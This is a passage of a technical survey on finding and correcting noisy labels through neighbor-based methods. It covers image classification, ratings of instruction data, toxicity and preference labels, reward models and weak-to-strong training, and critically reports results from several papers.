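Propagation always assigns one of the known classes, even to an image that belongs to none of them. NGC, or Noisy Graph Cleaning, from Wu and colleagues, combines propagation with a filter that removes such images. It repeats these steps while it trains an image classifier:

1. Build a k-NN graph from the network's current embeddings.
2. Propagate with α = 0.5. The starting scores are the recorded labels for images that the method currently trusts and the network's own predictions for the others.
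3. Keep an image if its score for the recorded label is above chance, or if its highest score for any class is above a fixed cutoff. Remove the others along with their edges.
4. Among the remaining images of each class, trust only the largest group that edges connect.
5. Train on the trusted images, with an added loss that pulls the embeddings within each group together.

Wu and colleagues left out one component at a time and measured test accuracy.

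| Version | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.6% | 75.9% | 62.7% |
| Without propagation | 85.9% | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| Without removing low scores | 89.7% | 73.2% | 37.8% |
| Without the largest-group rule | 81.2% | 67.2% | 35.2% |

Propagation helped in every case, but the largest-group rule mattered more, especially at 80% noise. In that test, NGC reached 62.7%, against 57.7% for the best competing method. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the best competitor was ahead, at 91.9%.

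The largest-group rule can catch some clustered errors that a vote would confirm. If safe replies about medicine doses are labeled "harmful" but have no edges to truly harmful replies, they form a smaller, separate "harmful" group, and the rule drops them. A few stray edges could join the two groups, so low-scoring examples have to be removed first. The rule can also drop correctly labeled examples when a class consists of several clusters. If most dog photographs show dogs on grass, it may discard the ones that show dogs in snow.

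### Replacing the graph with a training penalty

Iscen, Valmadre and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels*, apply the same idea without a graph of the whole dataset. They add a penalty to the classifier's training loss:

loss = (1 − α) · (error on the recorded labels) + α · (difference from the neighbors' predictions)

The second part penalizes the network when its class probabilities for an image differ from the similarity-weighted average of its probabilities for the image's nearest neighbors in the same small batch of training images. This discourages the network from memorizing a wrong label, because it would then have to predict a different class for that image than for similar ones. The two parts correspond to the two sums that propagation minimizes.

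On CIFAR-10, α = 0.9 worked best at every noise level above zero. At high noise levels, the penalty had to start in the first epoch, before the network could memorize the label errors. On Clothing1M, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.4%, close to the best earlier results of 74.8%.

Iscen and colleagues' comparison with label smoothing suggests that neighbors account for only part of such gains. Label smoothing mixes a little of every class into each training label and does not use neighbors. The researchers combined each method with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and tested them on miniImageNet at noise levels of 20%, 40% and 80%. The neighbor penalty did better in all six comparisons, but by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. Its advantage was largest at 80% noise, with wrong labels from a web image search. The network still fitted some of the wrong labels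 from the web, probably because the mislabeled images resemble the class they are labeled as.

### More cautious corrections

Several recent methods try not to replace a label outright when the evidence is weak. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) finetunes a text classifier and sets aside the examples that stay far from their recorded class in the classifier's embedding space. It then uses the neighbors of each such example to list possible labels with probabilities. If no label is probable enough, it keeps the two most probable and uses a second model to choose between them.

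Two methods for data that already form a graph also change labels gradually or selectively. *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (2026) blends each recorded label with the predictions for neighboring examples, and gives the label more weight the more likely it is to be right. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) requires stronger support from neighbors before it overwrites a label in a region where the language model is usually reliable. According to the paper, errors can otherwise accumulate over repeated rounds of retraining.

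### Where propagation goes wrong

Clustered errors can spread to correctly labeled examples. Suppose the same path of four safe replies has the labels +1, −1, −1 and +1, so both middle labels are wrong. At α = 0.5, no label changes. At α = 0.9, the setting that repaired the single error, the middle replies score −0.25 and the outer ones −0.06, so all four are labeled "harmful". The wrong labels spread because the middle replies have more edges and therefore more influence.

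Shao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Learning with Manifold-Based Data Splitting for Noisy Label Correction*, try to confine such clusters. They divide the images with each recorded label into groups of near neighbors and assign the groups at random to five subsets, so a small cluster of errors ends up mostly in one subset. They train a network on each subset, build a graph from each network's embeddings, and propagate every subset's labels over every graph. A majority vote among the resulting 50 suggestions decides each label. On Clothing1M, this gave 75.17% accuracy, compared with 69.21% for ordinary training and 74.81% for the best competing method.

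The protection depends on the size of the cluster. With 6,000 replies labeled "harmful" and the researchers' setting of 20 packages per class, each package holds 300 replies. A cluster of 1,000 errors takes up at least part of four packages, which would usually land in three or more of the five subsets, leaving too few unaffected subsets to outvote the errors.

Trusted labels inside the cluster are a more direct remedy. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for Relational Deep Learning* (2026) describes Correct-and-Smooth, a method that spreads a model's errors over the graph and then spreads its labels. Suppose a weak model gives two linked replies a probability of 0.8 of being harmful, and an expert finds that the first is safe. The error on that reply is −0.8. With α = 0.9 and no other edges, propagation passes −0.38 to the second reply, whose probability falls to 0.42, so it now counts as safe.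 This works only if linked examples tend to have similar errors, so the method can use the repeated mistakes that make a vote fail. But someone has to check at least one example in each cluster.

Edges between classes cause a different problem, because their effect accumulates with distance. Suppose two classes are equally common and 5% of the edges, spread evenly, link examples from different classes. An example one step away then shares the starting example's class 95% of the time, but this falls to 80% after five steps and 67% after ten. With a high α, much of the evidence comes from such distances, so scores near a class boundary become similar on both sides. If the embedding doesn't represent the concept at all, as with the exam answers grouped by subject and not by truth, even direct neighbors provide no information about the label. Propagation then gives the answers in each region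 whichever label is more common there.

Propagation labels only the examples in the graph. Iscen and colleagues point out that classifying a new example means building a new graph, which is inefficient. Rebuilding the graph can also change earlier results, since a new example may link two groups that had no connection before. These problems matter little to someone cleaning a fixed dataset once. To label later examples, Pukdee and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on the propagated labels, and Bai and colleagues take a vote among those labels.

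## Checking ratings and safety labels made by language models

To teach a chatbot to follow instructions, developers finetune a pretrained model on example requests paired with answers. Public collections contain hundreds of thousands of these examples, many of them poor, so developers often ask a language model to rate each one, then train only on those with the highest ratings. The ratings are weak labels, and developers can look for mistakes in them with a neighbor check. Researchers have also run this check on labels that mark comments and conversations as harmful.

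### Correcting ratings of instruction data

DS2, a method from Pang and colleagues, starts with 300,000 examples from five public collections and works in five steps:

1. A language model rates each example for rarity, complexity and informativeness and gives it an overall score from 1 to 10. DS2 merges the scores 1 to 4 and the scores 9 and 10, which leaves a scale from 0 to 5.
2. An embedding model, bge-large-en-v1.5, turns each request and its answer into one vector.
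3. HOC estimates the transition matrix for the six scores from the ratings of each example and its two nearest neighbors.
4. DS2 ranks the examples and sets the cutoffs as SimiFeat-R does, then replaces each score below its cutoff with the one that has the most support among the neighbors.
5. DS2 selects the 10,000 examples with the highest scores. Among examples with equal scores, it prefers those least similar to their nearest neighbors, to make the selection more diverse.

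Pang and colleagues ran this with three raters: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. According to the estimated matrices, all three made many errors. GPT-4o-mini made the fewest and mostly confused adjacent scores, such as 3 and 4. The other two models' errors varied more widely.

Llama and Mistral also gave most examples a 3. But HOC assumes that the most common label within each true class is the correct one. If Llama rates most truly excellent examples 3, that assumption fails for the class that matters most to the selection.

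A common score also tends to win votes. Pang and colleagues found that correction lowered many high ratings to 3, so DS2 replaces a score only if repeated rounds of the check flag it often enough and the neighbors support the new score strongly enough. Even with this limit, the correction left fewer examples rated 5 and many more rated 3.

### How much the correction adds

The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, which cover knowledge, truthfulness, reasoning and multilingual question answering. The last two columns both use 10,000 examples, or 3.3% of the data, and the same preference for diversity, and differ only in the correction.

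| Model trained | Rater | All 300,000 examples | DS2, original ratings | DS2, corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama | 57.7 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 57.7 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| | Mistral | 57.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama | 50.6 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 50.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| | Mistral | 50.6 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.4 |
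| | GPT-4o-mini | 38.0 | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| | Mistral | 38.0 | 37.7 | 38.0 |

Training Llama 3.1 on the selected 3.3% of the data beat training it on everything by 2.5 to 3.7 points. Most of that gain came from selecting by the original ratings, and correcting them added 0.4 to 1.2 points. For Llama 2, training on the selected data never beat training on the full dataset. Llama 3.1 scored 57.4 when trained on 10,000 random examples, almost the same as when trained on all 300,000, so a large part of the data was redundant whatever its quality.

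AlpaGasus, an earlier method that selects by rating alone, gives a cleaner test of the correction because it has no diversity step. Across the three raters and the two newer models, correcting its ratings changed the five-benchmark average by −0.4 to +1.6 points, with a mean of about +0.6. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. One of the benchmarks uses only 200 math questions, and at 60% accuracy, the random choice of those questions alone gives the average a standard error of about 0.7 points. Still, the correction raised the average in 15 of 18 comparisons involving DS2, AlpaGasus and a third method, DEITA, which suggests a small real benefit, although the comparisons are not independent because they share corrected ratings and test questions.

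DS2's diversity step works against its score correction in one respect, because it favors examples that are far from their neighbors, and the corrected scores of those examples rest on the weakest evidence.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that two texts can differ in correctness because of a few words and still have nearly the same embedding. One of their two replies is that their ratings cover rarity and informativeness as well as correctness. This is reasonable, since similar requests with similar answers are probably about equally informative. But it also means that a well-written wrong answer can keep a high score.

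Their second reply is that HOC averages over all the neighborhoods in the dataset, so a few bad ones have little effect on the matrix. They cite earlier image experiments in which HOC outperformed other methods even though about 20% of neighborhoods contained more than one class. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but mixed neighborhoods also bias the estimate in one direction, as in the earlier two-class example, and more data would not remove that bias.

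The reply does not cover step 4, because DS2 replaces an individual score based on that example's neighbors. Suppose 6,000 of the 300,000 examples have correct ratings but lie among examples that should have a different score. They make up 2% of the data, so the matrix barely changes. But their scores differ from their neighbors' scores, so they rank near the bottom and are among the first to get a new score. If the matrix implies 30,000 replacements, up to a fifth of them could replace a correct rating. Repeating the check doesn't help, because the neighbors stay much the same.

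To support the assumption that neighbors share a score, Pang and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples, each with its two nearest neighbors and GPT-4o-mini's ratings of all three. Only one of the eight groups has three identical ratings. Some of the disagreement looks like rating errors of the kind that neighbors can expose. For example, three nearly identical lists of uses for artificial intelligence got a 4, a 3 and a 1.

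The group with identical ratings is less encouraging. One request in it is to delete two words from "I ate the most delicious dinner ever" and leave a valid sentence. The answer, "I ate most delicious ever," is not a valid sentence, but it got a 2, the same rating as its two neighbors, whose answers are fine. A neighbor check would not flag this rating because it matches the others.

Pang and colleagues also found that, across the whole dataset, the average difference between Llama's rating of an example and its neighbors' ratings was at most one point for 58.3% of examples before correction and 78.8% after. They take this as support for the assumption, but DS2 corrects a rating by moving it toward its neighbors' ratings, so agreement would rise even if the embedding had nothing to do with quality. Replacing the embedding model with SentenceBERT left the matrices nearly unchanged, but if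 both models group texts by topic, they could miss the same differences in quality.

A low corrected rating does not necessarily mean that an answer is wrong. In all eight examples of corrected ratings in the appendix, the score falls from 5 to between 0 and 2, but most of the answers are right. One correctly identifies a sentence as French, and another adds the right punctuation to a Bible verse. Low scores make sense for such simple tasks if the aim is to find complex and informative examples, but they would mislead a user looking for wrong answers. The main text does include a factually wrong answer that the model rated 5 and a person rated 1.

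Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, apply DS2's correction to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of about 300,000 examples. They separate scores of 0 to 2 from scores of 3 to 5, so a wrong correction matters only if it moves an example across that cutoff. A language model then combines and rewrites the low-scoring examples into 54,888 new ones. Models trained on the new examples did better on average than models trained on the full dataset, but this tests the rewriting more than the correction. Yang and colleagues describe the corrected scores as estimates for dividing the data, not as verified quality labels.

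### Safety labels and a human check

Human reviewers checked some corrections to safety labels. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used a sentence-embedding model to apply HOC and the ranking from SimiFeat-R to 11 datasets for training harmless language models. Seven of the datasets come from Civil Comments, which contains about two million online comments labeled for properties such as toxicity, insult and threat. The other four contain conversations with chatbots. People supplied many of the labels, so these weak labels come more from crowds than from models.

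The method replaced between 2.2% and 15.1% of the labels in each dataset, or 6.16% on average. It replaced 4.82% of the toxicity labels, but the estimated matrix implies far more errors. According to the matrix, people labeled 29.7% of the non-toxic comments "toxic" and 22.7% of the toxic comments "non-toxic". At those rates, at least 29.7% of all comments would be labeled "toxic", whatever the true share of toxic comments, but only about 14% are. The matrix therefore cannot describe the whole dataset. It may describe a sample with equal numbers of both labels, or the neighborhoods may have mixed toxic and non-toxic comments.

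For the human check, reviewers at the researchers' company relabeled 1,000 comments whose toxicity label the method had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They disagreed with the original label for 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the others. Zhu and colleagues report that the method found 415 of 604 errors, or 68.7%. But flagged comments made up half of this sample and less than 5% of the dataset. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives a very different result:

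| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all comments | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Labels that reviewers called wrong | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| Resulting wrong labels, as a share of all comments | 2.0% | 18.0% |

By this calculation, about 20% of the toxicity labels are wrong and the method finds a tenth of them. Its F1 is 0.16, compared with 0.33 for flagging every label. The original data counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its raters called it toxic, and the new reviewers may have used a different standard, which could explain some of the 189 disagreements. A flagged label was still more than twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so the flags are useful for deciding which labels to review first.

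Automatically replacing the 1,000 flagged labels introduced more errors than it fixed, according to the reviewers. Each comment has only two possible labels, so the replacements corrected 415 labels and made 585 wrong.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that the method saves about 90% of the human work of finding toxic comments mislabeled "non-toxic". They assume that such errors make up 3% of all comments, so a reviewer reading random "non-toxic" comments would find about one error in every 29. Reviewers judged 37.9% of the comments that the method relabeled "toxic" to be toxic. If errors among "non-toxic" comments were as common as the 18.9% found in the unflagged sample, the saving would be about 50%.

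Replacing the labels nevertheless improved the classifiers' F1 for toxicity. Zhu and colleagues finetuned BERT and GPT-2 on the original and the replaced labels and tested them on the 2,000 comments from the human check. F1 rose from 47.3 to 53.9 for BERT and from 41.3 to 55.2 for GPT-2, probably because 903 of the 1,000 replacements changed "non-toxic" to "toxic". Training on more examples labeled toxic makes a classifier predict this rare class more often, which can raise F1 even if the labels become less accurate overall. Lowering the cutoff for "toxic" might have raised F1 similarly with the original labels.

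Zhu and colleagues also tested on only the comments and conversations whose original and corrected labels agreed. On these examples, replacing labels raised BERT's F1 from 72.5 to 74.3 for toxicity and from 37.6 to 51.0 for threats, but raised its accuracy on one set of conversations only from 91.6% to 92.1%. These test sets somewhat favor the corrected labels, because most of their examples have the same labels as their neighbors.

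### Why preference labels are harder

One of the four conversation datasets, Anthropic's Harmless, contains comparisons. Each example is a pair of conversations and a label for the less harmful one. To use their method, Zhu and colleagues split each pair, labeling the preferred conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". The estimated matrix was

| True class | Recorded "harmless" | Recorded "harmful" |
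|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| Harmful | 0.502 | 0.498 |

The matrix's rows are identical, so the label gives no information about the true class. Such a matrix is not invertible, so HOC's guarantee does not apply. Zhu and colleagues explain that both conversations in a pair can be harmful, yet one gets the label "harmless". The split also breaks the neighbor check, because most pairs differ only in the chatbot's last reply. The two conversations are therefore likely to be close neighbors, but they always have opposite labels.

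BERT's accuracy on the split labels was 49.7%, no better than chance. After the method replaced 15.1% of them, accuracy reached 68.8% on test data corrected the same way. This is weak evidence that the new labels are right, because a neighbor vote makes similar conversations share a label, which alone makes labels easier to predict.

The alternative is to keep the comparison whole, which requires an embedding for the pair of answers. One option is to join the two answers' vectors end to end. Suppose the first entry of an embedding reflects the topic and the second reflects politeness. For a question about cooking, the polite answer's embedding is (5, 2) and the curt one's is (5, 1). For a question about taxes, they are (−5, 2) and (−5, 1). The joined vectors, (5, 2, 5, 1) and (−5, 2, −5, 1), have a cosine similarity of −0.82, although both comparisons are between a polite answer and a curt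 one.

Subtracting one answer's vector from the other gives (0, 1) in both cases, so the two comparisons become perfect neighbors. Swapping the answers reverses both the sign of the difference and the label. But subtraction also removes the question, and politeness may matter more in a reply to a complaint than in a tax calculation. If one answer is wrong only because of a dropped minus sign, the difference between the vectors will be small and may consist mostly of unrelated details. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, comparisons that differ in length become neighbors and their labels support one another.

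Another difficulty is that the noise varies between comparisons. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 a.m. and one answer moves it to 2 p.m., so nearly every rater will prefer the other answer. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other sympathy, and raters will disagree. A single transition matrix would assign both comparisons the same chance of error. HOC can estimate separate matrices for small regions of the embedding space, but a clear comparison and an ambiguous one about the same topic may lie in the same region.

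Their experiments use single answers, each with a true label of good or bad, and leave comparisons to future work. They note that products can easily collect clicks and likes on one answer, whereas users rarely compare several. CleanRM trains a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers and guides its further training. It estimates two error rates for every answer x: μ(x), the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν(x), the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. It then converts the recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into

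r̂ = (r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. Over many labels, these values average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. CleanRM finds μ and ν by adjusting them until the converted labels match those of similar answers in a small trusted set, measuring similarity with a language model's embeddings. The method therefore still needs an embedding in which similar answers are about equally good.

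Pan and colleagues compared CleanRM with HOC and SelectiveRM, an earlier method they introduced in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). SelectiveRM uses no trusted labels. It matches each recorded rating with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out a fixed share of the ratings, the ones that match worst. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means the model's predictions are worse than predicting the average every time.

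| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| HOC, one matrix | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Correcting with a single matrix worked better than no correction on all three datasets, and methods that treat each answer separately did better still. But Pan and colleagues generated the label errors artificially, making the chance of an error depend on another model's prediction for each answer, which favors methods designed for noise that varies between answers. SelectiveRM's result suggests that similarity between answers is still useful when a single matrix is too crude.

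The SelectiveRM paper also estimates the noise in real datasets with Cleanlab, a tool based on confident learning. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of the labels in the three datasets above, 39.0% in HH-RLHF (the Anthropic collection that includes the harmlessness comparisons), and 47.8% in SHP, another set of human preferences. Many of the flagged labels in the last two may be correct. If a good answer loses to a better one, it is labeled "rejected", and a detector that scores the answer alone will flag that label.

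Pan and colleagues point out that error rates specific to each answer generally cannot be worked out from noisy labels alone. They gave CleanRM true labels for 5% of the training data, and on UltraFeedback the gains leveled off at about 60% of those labels. For a dataset of 100,000 answers, that would be about 3,000 trusted labels.

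## Filtering and relabeling by neighbors in weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, the strong model that learns from the weak labels can also provide the embeddings used to check them. EleutherAI tried this and got worse results than when it trained on the unchanged weak labels. Another group mixed a little of the neighbors' labels into each weak label and reported small gains.

### A neighbor vote inside Llama

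EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters, as the student. It tested them on 25 text datasets, 22 of them from Burns and colleagues. Every model was almost perfect on four datasets, so only the other 21 could show a difference. On all 21, Llama finetuned on Qwen's labels had a higher AUROC than Qwen.

To check the labels, EleutherAI ran the training examples through Llama before any finetuning and kept the activations from layer 16. It then fitted two probes to these activations and Qwen's labels. One was a k-NN vote with k = 50, and the other was logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights. EleutherAI used each probe in three ways:

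1. Predict the test examples with the probe, without finetuning Llama.
2. Drop the 10% of training examples whose weak labels the probe disagrees with most, then finetune Llama on the rest.
3. Replace all the weak labels with the probe's predictions, then finetune Llama on those.

All three did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. The probes beat the finetuned student on a few datasets but did badly on many others, and some PGR values were extremely low. PGR exaggerates failures when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. If the supervisor's AUROC is 0.90 and the ceiling is 0.92, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 has a PGR of −5.

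Dropping 10% of the labels could not have helped much. If 250 of 1,000 weak labels are wrong and all 100 dropped labels are among them, the error rate falls from 25% to 16.7%. If only 60 of the dropped labels are wrong, it falls to 21.1%, and the student loses 40 correct labels.

EleutherAI tried a third filter, TopoFilter, which comes from earlier research on image labels. It first links each example to those of its nearest neighbors that have the same recorded label and keeps only the largest connected group for each label, much like NGC's largest-group rule. It then drops any remaining example whose label has too little support among its neighbors, based on a cutoff ζ. EleutherAI used k = 50 in both steps and adjusted ζ to remove 10% of the data, but on seven datasets the first step alone removed more than that. TopoFilter didn't beat ordinary training either.

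The choice of k and layer doesn't seem to be the problem, since no combination was clearly better than the original settings. The middle layers did slightly better than the early and late ones. As k rose above 50, the vote slowly became more accurate on a few datasets but steadily less accurate on most. Correlated errors alone would only make the accuracy level off, so the steady decline suggests that wider neighborhoods contain more and more examples with a different true label.

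The baseline was also hard to beat, because EleutherAI's default training loss already lets the student overrule its supervisor. This is the log-confidence loss from Burns and colleagues, which trains the student toward

target = (1 − α) · (weak label) + α · (student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1)

with α = 0.5. Suppose Qwen gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, and Llama currently gives it 80%. Llama's prediction rounds to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, and the label has changed sides. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

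EleutherAI also tried relabeling the data with the finetuned student's own predictions and training a fresh copy of Llama on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve the results. EleutherAI concludes that ordinary training may already elicit nearly all of Llama's knowledge about these tasks, but warns that the result may not hold for larger models.

### Mixing in a little of the neighbors' labels

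Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use neighbors more cautiously, as one part of a larger method. (Hao Lang is not the Lang who proposed the expansion condition.) Their student is Qwen-14B, supervised by either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The tasks come from SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a story). In the multiple-choice datasets, each example pairs a question with one candidate answer, and the label marks that answer as right or wrong.

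The method first estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, where "I" is the strong model. Lang, Huang and Li have the strong model answer questions from ARC, a set of science exam questions with known answers. They then train an added classifier on the strong model to predict which questions it gets right. On the target task, a question with a P(IK) above 0.8 gets the strong model's own answer as its label. The others keep their weak labels, which the method smooths:

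new label = α · l(x) + (1 − α) · Σ_j a_j · l(x_j)

a_j = e^(z·z_j/τ) / Σ_m e^(z·z_m/τ)

Here l(x) is the weak label, written as a probability, and z is the example's embedding from the strong model's final layer. The weights a_j add up to 1 and are larger for more similar examples. With τ = 0.1 and embeddings of length 1, an example with a similarity of 0.9 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.8.

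With α = 0.9, the original label keeps at least 90% of the weight. A weak label of 0.60 becomes 0.54 even if every similar example has a label of 0, so it still counts as "right". Only labels between about 0.44 and 0.56 can cross 0.5. The sum covers only the 32 examples in the current training batch. If the training set has 10,000 examples, the most similar of the other 31 is on average about the 310th nearest in the whole set. The smoothing therefore mostly makes labels a little less confident, using examples that may not be very similar.

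The table shows test accuracy with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Strong model, weak labels unchanged | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Smoothing only | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| P(IK) training, weak labels unchanged | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| P(IK) and the strong model's own answers, no smoothing | 90.2% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
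| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Strong model, true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The full method beat all the baselines on each task. Its PGR was 71% on SciQ, 41% on BoolQ and 45% on CosmosQA, compared with 45%, 18% and 21% for training on the unchanged weak labels. Smoothing contributed little to this, raising accuracy by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 points when added to the rest of the method. Without P(IK), smoothing raised accuracy by 1.8 points on SciQ and 1.4 on BoolQ but did not raise it on CosmosQA. Some of this variation is probably chance, since an accuracy of 90% on SciQ's 1,000 test questions has a standard error of almost a point.

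Part of the gain may also come from making every label less confident, which can reduce overfitting, as label smoothing did in Iscen and colleagues' image experiments. Averaging over random members of the batch instead of similar ones would show how much similarity matters.

A larger part of the improvement comes from the true labels for ARC. When Lang, Huang and Li trained the student on the P(IK) task but left all the weak labels unchanged, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on SciQ (about three quarters of the full method's gain), 1.7 on BoolQ (about two thirds) and 0.9 on CosmosQA (about a third).

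The P(IK) classifier may also learn to recognize right answers, which is simpler than learning whether the strong model knows the answer. Of the six sample questions that Lang, Huang and Li print, the three with a P(IK) above 99% have a right answer attached, and the three below 14% have a wrong one, such as "acid snow" for what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain. If the strong model tends to accept any plausible answer, it will judge the right answers correctly and the wrong ones incorrectly, so a classifier trained to predict its successes would learn to recognize right answers. Six examples are too few to confirm this, but it would explain why P(IK) training helps even when no label changes.

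The two experiments differ in how much neighbors can change the labels. EleutherAI used neighbors to remove or replace labels, while smoothing at α = 0.9 can rarely reverse one. In EleutherAI's tests, the neighbors' labels all came from the weak model. In the full selective method, some are the strong model's own confident answers, which may not repeat the weak model's mistakes and act somewhat like the trusted labels in label propagation. Neither experiment shows that neighbors alone add much to ordinary training.

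### Why checking the labels added so little

One explanation is that ordinary finetuning already relies on the strong model's representations. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes this for linear regression. The student copies the weak model's error along the directions it learns, but training strongly reduces that error along the remaining directions. Li and Cai also describe earlier theory in which the student's gain depends on its misfit, meaning how far its predictions end up from the weak labels.

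This suggests why a neighbor filter might be redundant. It flags labels that conflict with those of nearby examples in the strong model's embedding space, which are probably also the ones the student is slowest to fit. EleutherAI stopped training when performance on held-out weak labels peaked, so the student may never have learned many of them. The most harmful mistakes fit the strong model's representations, so a neighbor vote doesn't remove them.

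EleutherAI's filters made results worse, and redundancy would only explain a lack of improvement. The probes' direct predictions were also poor, which suggests that Llama's frozen activations don't separate the classes well enough. The decline with larger k suggests the same, as do the poor results that Dang and colleagues got from frozen Llama models. Clustered errors can't explain Dang and colleagues' results, because the neighbors' labels were uncorrupted.

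Logistic regression doesn't depend on distances, yet it also failed on many datasets. Either the frozen activations lack a clear linear direction for these concepts, or the weak labels are too poor for the regression to find it. Finetuning is less restricted because it changes the activations, and in Burns and colleagues' experiments it made the true concept easier to read from them.

Clustered errors probably contribute too, since Qwen is likely to repeat its mistakes on similar texts. To measure this effect, one could repeat EleutherAI's experiment after replacing Qwen's errors with the same number of random ones. If the vote then worked, clustering would be the main cause of the original failure; if it still failed, the cause would be the embedding.

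### The cost of discarding hard questions

Filters can also hurt the student by removing the examples it would learn most from. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied this with math problems. The weak model answers each question ten times, and the filter keeps the question if the most common answer appears often enough. This filter doesn't use neighbors.

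A stricter cutoff always raised the share of kept labels that were correct, but the student improved only up to a point and then got worse. The strictest cutoffs kept mostly questions that were easy for the weak model. The average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They finetuned the strong model on the filtered questions, had it answer the discarded ones ten times each, and put back the ones where its answers mostly agreed. They then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set. The table shows the best results for each stage, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

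| Student and weak model | Test | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered | Filtered, then refilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and 8B | GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 70B and 8B | MATH | 18.2% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| Deepseek 67B and 7B | GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| Deepseek 67B and 7B | MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Most of the gain came from the first filter. The second stage added 0.6 to 1.8 points, and on MATH, whose main test has 500 questions, 1.2 points is six questions. Putting back the discarded questions without checking their new answers lowered accuracy or left it unchanged in all four GSM8K tests of this step with Llama. The best cutoff also varied between tasks, so a user without true labels would have trouble finding it.

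These results show that ordinary training doesn't always elicit everything the strong model can do. The labels here are whole worked solutions, and imitating bad reasoning may harm a student more than learning a few wrong yes/no answers. The weak model's agreement with itself also provides different evidence from a neighbor vote, because it directly measures the weak model's uncertainty on each question.

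The loss of hard questions is probably a minor reason for EleutherAI's results. Its filters usually removed only 10% of the data, and neither the direct predictions nor the relabeling removed anything. But a neighbor filter with a stricter cutoff could lose hard questions, because the labels of isolated examples and examples near a class boundary tend to differ from the majority label of their neighbors.

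### Learning which labels to trust

A detector can also learn from examples to recognize wrong labels from a model's activations, instead of comparing labels with one another. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small neural network that uses a weak model's last-layer activation at the final token of its answer to predict whether the answer is right. Training requires true labels, but these can come from another benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues train the network on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and apply it to five other question sets.

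They then finetuned the strong model on the weak labels with the highest trust scores. The table gives average accuracy on the five sets for several students. The weak model was the smallest in the student's family, with 1 billion parameters for OLMo2 and 0.6 billion for Qwen3.

| Student | No finetuning | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
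| OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

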